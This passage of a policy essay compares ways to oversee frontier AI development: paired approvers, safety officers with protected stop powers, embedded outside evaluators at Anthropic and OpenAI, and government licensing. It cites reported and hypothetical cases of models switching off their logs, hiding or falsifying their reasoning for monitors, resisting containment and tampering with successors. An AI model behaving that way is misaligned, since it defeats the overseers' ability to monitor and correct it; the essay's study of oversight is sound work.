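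A more serious objection is that people take less care when they know someone else is checking, and that it becomes less clear who is responsible. The arithmetic above assumes that each approver works as hard in a group as alone. If having a colleague raises each approver's rate of missed dangers from 20% to 45%, two approvers together pass about 20% of unsafe runs (0.45 × 0.45), no better than one approver working alone.

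One remedy is to have every approver judge the whole case and write down a decision, with reasons, before seeing what the others decided. This would work better than making each approver answer for a separate subject, such as containment, security or the quality of the tests. Separate subjects would make it clear whom to blame, but nobody would be double-checking anybody, and the low error rates in the table come entirely from double-checking.

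A related danger is that approvers sign out of routine, which becomes more likely as requests increase. Someone who approves two hundred runs a year, rather than four, will end up glancing at the first page instead of studying each one. The Energy Department's requirement that both people understand the task would also rule out some otherwise appealing candidates, such as a distinguished director who can't understand a safety evaluation. Missile crews train for several days every month in simulators and classrooms, according to Wiese, and approvers could have drills too. The developer might occasionally submit a safety case with a deliberate flaw and see who signs it, which would also give it real error rates to replace the invented ones.

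Finally, any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Microsoft's framework is an example, although its threshold triggers tests rather than a requirement for signatures. Microsoft screens a model for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. A team could carry out four rounds at 30% each without triggering the screening, even though together they would use more computing power than the original training. Microsoft also tests the models its framework covers at least every six months, so it would probably notice, but by then the training would be over.

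An approval rule should therefore count all the computing power that has gone into a model and its predecessors since the last approval. The scheduler could keep that total automatically, at least for a developer that trains everything on one company's machines, but this would be harder if the work were spread across several cloud providers. The total would also miss a new model that acquires much of its ability by learning from an older one's answers, which takes little computing power. For reports to a project's leaders, Hastings-Woodhouse combines three triggers: a regular schedule, growth in effective compute, and the appearance of any capability on a list drawn up in advance. If the same three also triggered a vote, a team that split its runs would still have to go to the panel at the next scheduled date, or sooner if the model showed a listed capability.

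## Safety officers hold a protected power to stop

A panel of approvers sees a training run only when somebody asks for signatures. A developer's safety staff work with the models every day, so they are usually the first to notice when a model starts hiding what it does. Some people would therefore give a named safety officer the authority to stop a training run, an internal use or a release on her own, and would prevent management from quietly taking that authority away.

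One argument for giving safety officers this power is that they may have better information than the directors. Suppose a tester reports that a model switched off its log in four of fifty runs and that nobody knows why. By the time the finding reaches the directors, two managers may have shortened it to "minor logging anomalies, under investigation". A safety officer who has read the original report can act on it that afternoon.

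A safety officer also needs job protection. If she expects to be fired the first time she stops something, she will save the power for the worst case, and she may not recognize that case when it comes.

American banks and nuclear plants have employed people in roughly this position for years, and federal rules limit how much their employers can pressure them. The bank rules protect the officer but give her no power to stop anything, while the nuclear rules provide for that power but protect the holder's job less directly. An AI developer that wanted its safety officers to have a protected power to stop training or deployment would have to combine the protection in the bank rules with the power in the nuclear rules.

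### Risk chiefs at banks

Under the Federal Reserve's rule *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), a bank holding company (the parent company of a bank) with at least $100 billion in assets must appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. But the rule has no clause on who may dismiss the officer, so a chief executive with ordinary authority over staff could do it.

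The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, protects the risk chief's independence at banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The *OCC Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards for Certain Large Insured National Banks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, require the board or its risk committee to approve the risk chief's appointment or removal, and to approve her pay each year. She has unrestricted access to the directors, and no executive from a business unit may oversee her staff.

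Under the guidelines, the risk unit should also tell the board or its risk committee when its view of a risk differs significantly from the chief executive's. Making this a duty protects a risk officer better than a right would, because going over her boss's head looks disloyal unless her job requires it.

Neither set of rules lets her cancel a trade or a loan. Her influence comes earlier, since at a large national bank her unit designs the framework of risk limits, the directors approve it, and the business units are supposed to stay within it.

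Regulators have begun to loosen these rules. In December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed raising its asset threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion to reduce the burden on banks that pose less risk to the system. That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) included no final version by December 2. Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026) reports that new rules direct bank examiners to focus on material financial risks. Examiners may now find it harder to object to a weak reporting line before it costs a bank money.

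### Hold points at nuclear plants

At a nuclear plant, quality assurance staff check that others have done safety work correctly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* requires them to report to a level of management that gives them enough authority, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The people responsible for the program must have direct access to the managers they need, and nobody may inspect their own work.

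The criteria also provide for hold points, stages of a job beyond which work may not continue until a designated representative of the company consents. If a job requires hold points, its documents must list them in advance.

This is an approval right, so the work can't continue without a signature. A developer could copy it by pausing a training run each time the computing power used doubles, and resuming only after the safety officer has seen new test results and signed. She wouldn't have to argue for the pause because it would already be scheduled. She would still need a separate power to stop the run between hold points, since a model can misbehave at any time.

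*Employee protection* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars nuclear companies from punishing an employee for reporting a possible safety violation or refusing to take part in one. A punished employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay damages. The nuclear regulator can also fine the company or revoke its license. But the rule allows discipline for legitimate reasons, so a case may depend on whether the company dismissed an engineer for her report or for missing deadlines, as the company will probably argue.

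An AI developer could not adopt this rule unchanged. It protects reports about possible breaches of nuclear safety law, but much of what an AI safety officer enforces is company policy. If a chief executive ignored the officer, or rewrote the policy first, she might have no legal violation to report.

| | Bank holding companies | Large national banks | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Board's risk committee and chief executive | One level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board | A management level that gives enough independence |
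| Appointment and removal | Company must appoint; no clause on removal | Board or its risk committee approves both | No specific clause |
| Pay | Must fit an objective view of risk | Board or its risk committee approves it each year | No specific clause, but the company may not cut it in retaliation |
| Disagreement with the chief executive | Officer reports risk problems to the committee | Risk unit reports the disagreement to the board or its risk committee | No specific clause |
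| Power to stop work | None | None | Consent at hold points, where a job requires them |

### The regulator outside the plant

Quality staff work for the plant's owner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plant, is a government agency, and its independence has a different basis from theirs.

Until the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it could not do both honestly. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The act let the president remove a commissioner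 for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress sets the NRC's budget and recovers most of it from the industry in fees, so no single plant can cut off its funding.

A developer's safety team is closer to the old Atomic Energy Commission than to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because it judges the risks of a technology on behalf of an organization that exists to build it. Better reporting lines can reduce this conflict of interest but can't remove it.

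Recent events also show how much the NRC's independence depends on the president. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the agency's structure, culture and regulations to help companies deploy more reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, 2026). The article lists the agency's program for handling staff dissent among the parts already overhauled. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of the grounds for removal in the 1974 act.

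The rules for company staff may change too. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed letting plants choose a different quality assurance framework, based on international standards. The agency did not specify in its announcement whether that framework would still require independence from cost and schedule. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposals would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Supporters of the overhaul think the old NRC blocked too much for too long, and people fear a powerful safety officer would do the same.

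### Whether independence makes banks safer

The best evidence on company risk officers comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk management, using measures such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during the crisis. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

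Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) looked more directly at reporting lines in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. In their sample of American banks, those whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity in 2007 and 2008 than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most of these share returns were still negative. Banks with more familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly did no better than others.

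Both results fit the argument for independence, but they don't establish that independence caused the banks to do better. A cautious board may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, and its bank would then have done well without the officer. For example, suppose half of all banks are cautious, and 80% of the cautious banks but only 20% of the others have a strong risk officer. Suppose cautious banks fail 5% of the time and the others 15%, whether or not they have a strong officer. Banks with a strong officer would then fail 7% of the time and those without one 13%. A researcher who couldn't measure caution might conclude that the officer had nearly halved the risk.

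Ellul and Yerramilli reduce this problem by following the same banks for many years, but a bank that becomes more careful may strengthen its risk team and cut its risks at the same time. Aebi and colleagues measured shareholders' returns, while an AI safety officer is mainly supposed to protect people who own no shares.

The bank rules also did not give these officers the power to stop anything, so the studies are evidence about rank and access to directors. They provide some support for copying the bank rules on who may appoint, pay and remove a safety officer, but almost no evidence for or against giving her a veto.

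Companies with good rules on paper can also fail badly. JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee in 2012, when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012).

### Silicon Valley Bank's empty chair

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of the year before it failed. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April 2022, and the bank did not name her successor, Kim Olson, until around the end of the year. During the vacancy, interest rates rose quickly and the bank's large holdings of long-term bonds lost much of their value. The bank collapsed in March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

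The Federal Reserve's review found that governance and risk management failures led to the collapse, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The vacancy was probably as much a symptom of these failures as a cause, because the bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it did have a risk chief. In the month Izurieta stepped back, the bank changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money there, which reduced the measured risk but not the real risk. A developer could similarly redefine a dangerous capability so that its new model no longer met the definition.

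The Federal Reserve's rule requires a company to appoint a risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one. If an AI developer's safety officer had only a veto, work could continue while the post was vacant. If work required the officer's approval, it would stop until the company named a replacement, so the chief executive would want to fill the post quickly. He might choose a friend, so the directors should approve the appointment and name a deputy in advance.

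### The position of AI safety staff

The head of risk at a large national bank is better protected from being fired than the safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither company's main risk policy requires the board to approve the firing of a safety officer.

Safety officers' pay is a separate problem. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. If someone in that post owned $5 million of the company's shares and stopping a launch reduced the share price by 7%, she would lose $350,000, or more than seven months' salary. She might stop the launch anyway, but a bank regulator would ask whether her pay was consistent with objective judgement.

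A developer could pay its safety officer entirely in cash, or sell her shares on fixed dates that she can't change. She would need to earn about as much as the executives she has to overrule, since low pay also signals low rank. In Ellul and Yerramilli's index, a risk officer's high pay relative to the chief executive's counts as a sign of strength. The shares that a founder such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan already holds would be harder to deal with, so it may be simpler to choose someone who isn't a founder.

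Safety staff who lose an argument can resign, and many have. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent systems, left and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Leike wrote that the team sometimes struggled to get enough. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week, and the company dissolved the team.

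Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described the Bing test in India, had resigned a month earlier. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although he believed refusing could cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the practice after it became public, and he kept the shares. A nuclear company's employment agreements may not contain terms that discourage staff from reporting safety violations.

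Leike moved to Anthropic, but employees have resigned from Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, another former employee who had resigned over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

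Resignations are weak evidence about who was right, because people who leave rarely publish the test results behind a dispute and some had other reasons to go. But they do show what happens when an objector has no power to stop the work. A resignation may briefly embarrass the company, but it also removes someone who understood the problem well and leaves the decision to colleagues who were more willing to accept the problem.

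### Two dozen worried insiders

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. She drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that some models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

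An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed pretraining a model to improve security. If this was the delay that Dario Amodei announced six days later, the decision came before the article and wasn't a response to it.

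Two dozen anonymous people can't show how common a view is in companies with thousands of staff, and some of them worked elsewhere. Their account is more credible because senior people have said similar things openly. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. He is one of the people best placed to know, yet Anthropic's policy gives the alignment lead no vote of his own.

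According to Mills, some insiders think researchers can solve the control problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Both groups include people with the knowledge that is supposed to justify giving safety officers a power to stop. An officer who wants training to end might halt every large run, while one who thinks the control problem can be solved might halt very few. Whoever appoints the officer would therefore greatly influence what gets built, even without ruling on any model themselves.

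### Too many stops, or none

A safety officer gets the blame if a model she allowed causes a disaster, but little credit if it helps cure a disease. That gives her a reason to stop work too often, and the more secure her job is, the harder it is to correct her. With an unlimited veto, she could shut down most of the business of a company that depends on training new models, even though nobody elected her and the shareholders can't remove her.

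I would be a reasonable answer to separate the power to stop quickly from the power to stop for good.

The officer could halt a training run, an internal use or a release for up to 14 days, giving written reasons and stating what result would satisfy her. A committee of independent directors would then have to extend the stop or lift it. If she wrongly stopped two training runs a year, the company would lose at most 28 days of work on them, and less if the committee met early.

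In the earlier example of the model that switched off its logs, the officer would stop both the March 1 launch and the engineers' own use of the model on February 20, and ask for six more weeks of tests. The committee would have until March 6 to decide. If the chief executive wanted to replace her on February 25, he would need the committee's approval, and the stop would remain in force even if she were replaced. The committee could still side with him, but he would have to persuade directors who had read her reasons.

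The opposite failure is harder to detect. An officer may come to see risks as her colleagues do, because she eats lunch with them, depends on them for test results and hopes to work with them again. If she has stopped nothing in three years, her record doesn't show whether the models were safe or she had lost her independence. Job protection makes this worse because it also makes a compliant officer harder to remove.

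A single fixed term of perhaps four years would limit the damage, because the safety officer would not be seeking reappointment and the directors would regularly choose a successor. The directors could also ask the testers who report to her, without managers present, which of their warnings she had decided not to act on.

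## Outside reviewers examine or approve the decision

A safety officer with a secure job still works for the developer and every day sees the people she would have to stop. An outside reviewer owns no shares in the developer, gets no promotion for a smooth launch, and may be free to tell the public what she found. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let such reviewers work inside their offices, though none of these reviewers appears to have the power to stop training or deployment.

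### A number just below two

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a good example of why outsiders should see what a company knows. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less sure in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

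The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which triggers its strictest safety recommendations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's own staff could have pointed this out, but they would have had to correct their employer publicly.

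Outside reviewers can also examine how a company develops and uses its models. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. A dangerous model might tamper with its successor long before anyone plans to release it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every internal use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with about the same access as its employees.

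A reviewer's access to information, freedom to publish and authority to block a launch are separate powers, though they are easy to confuse. A reviewer who can read every log but has signed a strict confidentiality agreement can warn only the company. If she is free to publish but sees only the finished model, she may have little to report. Even with full access and freedom to publish, she can't block a launch unless someone has given her that authority.

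### METR's desks at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given a METR team employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

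METR also has fairly broad freedom to publish. Anthropic can't veto a METR report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. He adds that METR has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those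 employees.

Those ties are a weakness, but METR still published its disagreement about the threshold. It would be hard to find people who understand these models and have no friends at the companies that build them.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data. The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

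The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its redaction rights may have been broader here because the work began two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories.

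Earlier in the year, METR had tested for risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Redaction may be getting heavier because the evidence now concerns how to build better models, which rivals would want to know.

In late November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company replied on December 4 that it could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne's committee, like other outsiders, therefore has to trust METR's judgement.

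Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in models that its clients can use soon.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

On September 12, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give embedded evaluators employee-level access as well. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but worries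 that OpenAI is backing away from the pledge, which its announcement didn't mention.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehavior that the company's own monitors may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

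Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Under these terms, OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

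The last restriction is serious for superintelligence because a developer might use its most capable system for months before releasing it, or never release it. If Transluce found that an internal model had switched off its own logs, it could not publish that finding, even if the model was writing much of OpenAI's code.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee if it has already tried OpenAI's staff and executives. This access may turn out to be more useful than the public report, because Transluce's analysts can't halt a release but the committee can, and it has no known analysts of its own.

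Apollo Research has a different restriction and can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' careless remarks, but it also makes it harder to report what an engineer says about, for instance, a monitor that was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

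Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security hole, but if assessors find that a model isn't ready for release, the public could hear about it after the launch.

### Thirty days to comment

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for outside review of Risk Reports. Anthropic selects reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and reasons to be candid, and they can't have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who pays them. They see nearly everything in the report, because Anthropic may redact only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They can publish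 their disagreements, including those about what Anthropic has withheld from the public, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

Such a review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions are significant. When these conditions first appeared in February, Williams and Freund called them narrow in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". In the autumn Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, which made the conditions easier to meet.

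The review still comes late. The chief executive and the officer normally approve a Risk Report before they send it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. In the earlier example of a March 1 launch, if the report went to the board on February 20, the reviewers might receive it on February 27 and publish on March 29, four weeks after the launch. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and trust consider a report, but even then it could come after the executives' decision. (Outsiders who comment informally on a draft may reach the executives sooner.)

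| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Section 3.6 review at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment | No payment; OpenAI covers computing | Policy doesn't specify |
| What the reviewer may not publish | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Redacted non-public information; any results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
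| Must the decision wait for the review? | No announced requirement | No announced requirement | No |
| Can the reviewer block a run or release? | No announced power | No announced power | No |

### Audits from 2028

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers can't lawfully skip these audits, whereas they can end a voluntary pilot if the reviewers cause them difficulty.

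An annual audit is poorly suited to stopping a particular model, because a developer could release one a week after an audit and might not face another for nearly a year. Auditors may also end up checking only paperwork. Anthropic already promises to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether its decisions were right. A company could pass such a review after making a bad decision, as long as the two required people signed it.

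Auditors may not be able to do much better yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could check. She wants companies to publish their evidence about risk so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards.

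Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but in September it was still a plan. A shared standard could be harder to weaken than a policy that one company can rewrite alone. But the three companies would have an obvious reason to choose a standard that their own models could already meet.

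### A veto or a published objection

A company can read published criticism and launch anyway. Anthropic gives grounds for a stronger check in its own policy, where it writes that the best system would probably have third parties govern all frontier developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate. If that is right, it is fair to ask why one developer shouldn't start by letting third parties decide whether the safety argument for its next model is adequate.

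Legal responsibility is part of the answer. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability, which is plausible while they can only write reports. If a reviewer had to approve each release, the company could cite her approval after an accident, and victims might sue her as well. A mistaken refusal would also be expensive. On the earlier estimate, a 90-day delay could cost Anthropic $7.6 billion in sales, far more than a small nonprofit could pay in damages. A contract could protect the reviewer from such claims, but she would then bear little of the financial cost of her mistakes.

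The scarcity of experts is perhaps less of an obstacle than it sounds. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on one question during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Repeating that work four times a year at five developers would take about a dozen people working full time, and covering ten such questions would take around 120. At $1 million a person, that would cost $120 million a year, less than a third of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest annually. Finding 120 qualified people who don't already work for a developer would be harder than funding them.

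Outside reviewers depend on the developer, and giving them a veto would make that problem worse. Transluce expects to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with deeper access, but the two have not settled the details, so Transluce already has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. If reviewers could block a release worth billions, developers would have a much stronger reason to choose lenient ones. A reviewer should not have a veto while the company she reviews can choose and replace her.

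Reviewers need to act fastest during a training run, when 30 days is too long to wait for a report. An embedded reviewer who saw a run going wrong could reasonably have the same power as an engineer to pause it, while someone else decided whether to restart it. Before a run, a month of review does little harm. Before a release, the reviewer could start work when the company's own testers do.

For now, the science is too young and the people too few to support a general veto. Two narrower powers would address most of the problems at Anthropic and OpenAI. First, a decision should wait until the reviewers have reported and the approvers have answered them in writing, with a deadline so that a slow reviewer can't delay the work indefinitely. Second, the reviewers' finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold should bind the company, which would still decide how to respond within its own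 rules. Under that arrangement, METR and Anthropic could have disagreed about 1.97 in August, but the company would not have made the final classification.

### Evidence that a review changed something

There are a few signs that companies listen to outside reviewers. METR reports that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which the company could then fix. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, because it expected the company to revise the public text. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five redacted passages and a draft internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. The exchange apparently improved the report, but it came too late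 to affect whatever Anthropic had decided in February.

The review's influence in the autumn is harder to judge. METR questioned Anthropic's position on the threshold, and Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold and delayed its next pretraining run. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The review may have influenced those decisions, but Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still collecting data.

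To show whether a review influenced its decision, a company would have to write down its provisional decision before seeing the review. It would then have to record the reviewers' objections, its final decision, and the reasons for any difference, with the date of each. A few cases in which a company delayed a planned launch after reviewers objected would be much better evidence of influence than many favorable reviews.

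Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI begin in early December and should end around mid-January. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

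## Government holds the final say

Unlike an outside reviewer, who can only embarrass a developer, a government can order every developer in its territory to stop. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models three days after launching them, because the US Commerce Department had told it to deny all foreigners access to them. This is the clearest example of how government control of a frontier model might work in practice, and both supporters and opponents of such control can cite it.

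### People who never agreed to the risk

If a superintelligent system escaped its developer's control, most of the people it harmed would have had no say in the company's decisions, however well it was governed. Suppose a wise and unselfish chief executive correctly estimates that a training run has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, and thinks the benefits are worth it. He would still be taking that risk on behalf of eight billion people who never authorized him to, whereas at least some of them elected their government.

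A government can also require all developers in its country to pause at the same time. Anthropic would have less reason to fear pausing if its American rivals had to pause too.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Dario Amodei proposed to slow a race his own company was winning, and calls the present contest for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

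These arguments support public rules more strongly than official approval of each model. Most factories operate under general safety rules, but a new airliner's design needs approval because one mistake could kill hundreds of people. A superintelligent system seems closer to the airliner, but approval protects people only if officials can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

### Licenses, waiting periods and a worldwide halt

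The mildest serious proposal would require a license to release a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified third parties would test any model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

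By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block frontier training and internal use as well, through a well-defined administrative process. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days by default before using a significantly better model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen that wait substantially. Lifland (2026) supports both ideas in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thinks the wait is too short. His group's forecasting model predicts that the wait would delay AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

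A national pause doesn't bind other countries. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deployed them. Projects below that level would need no license. The IAEA model is weak on enforcement. The agency can inspect a country's nuclear sites and report what it finds, but enforcement falls to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

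Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the book's website, they argue that a plan that fails if Sam Altman refuses to go along is not a real plan. They say governments should consult experts on chips, data centers and monitoring foreign compliance, but developers "shouldn't be getting veto power" over efforts to shut down their own work. This is hard to dispute once a government has concluded that the work is intolerably dangerous. But developers hold much of the evidence about whether it is that dangerous, so officials would still have to question them.

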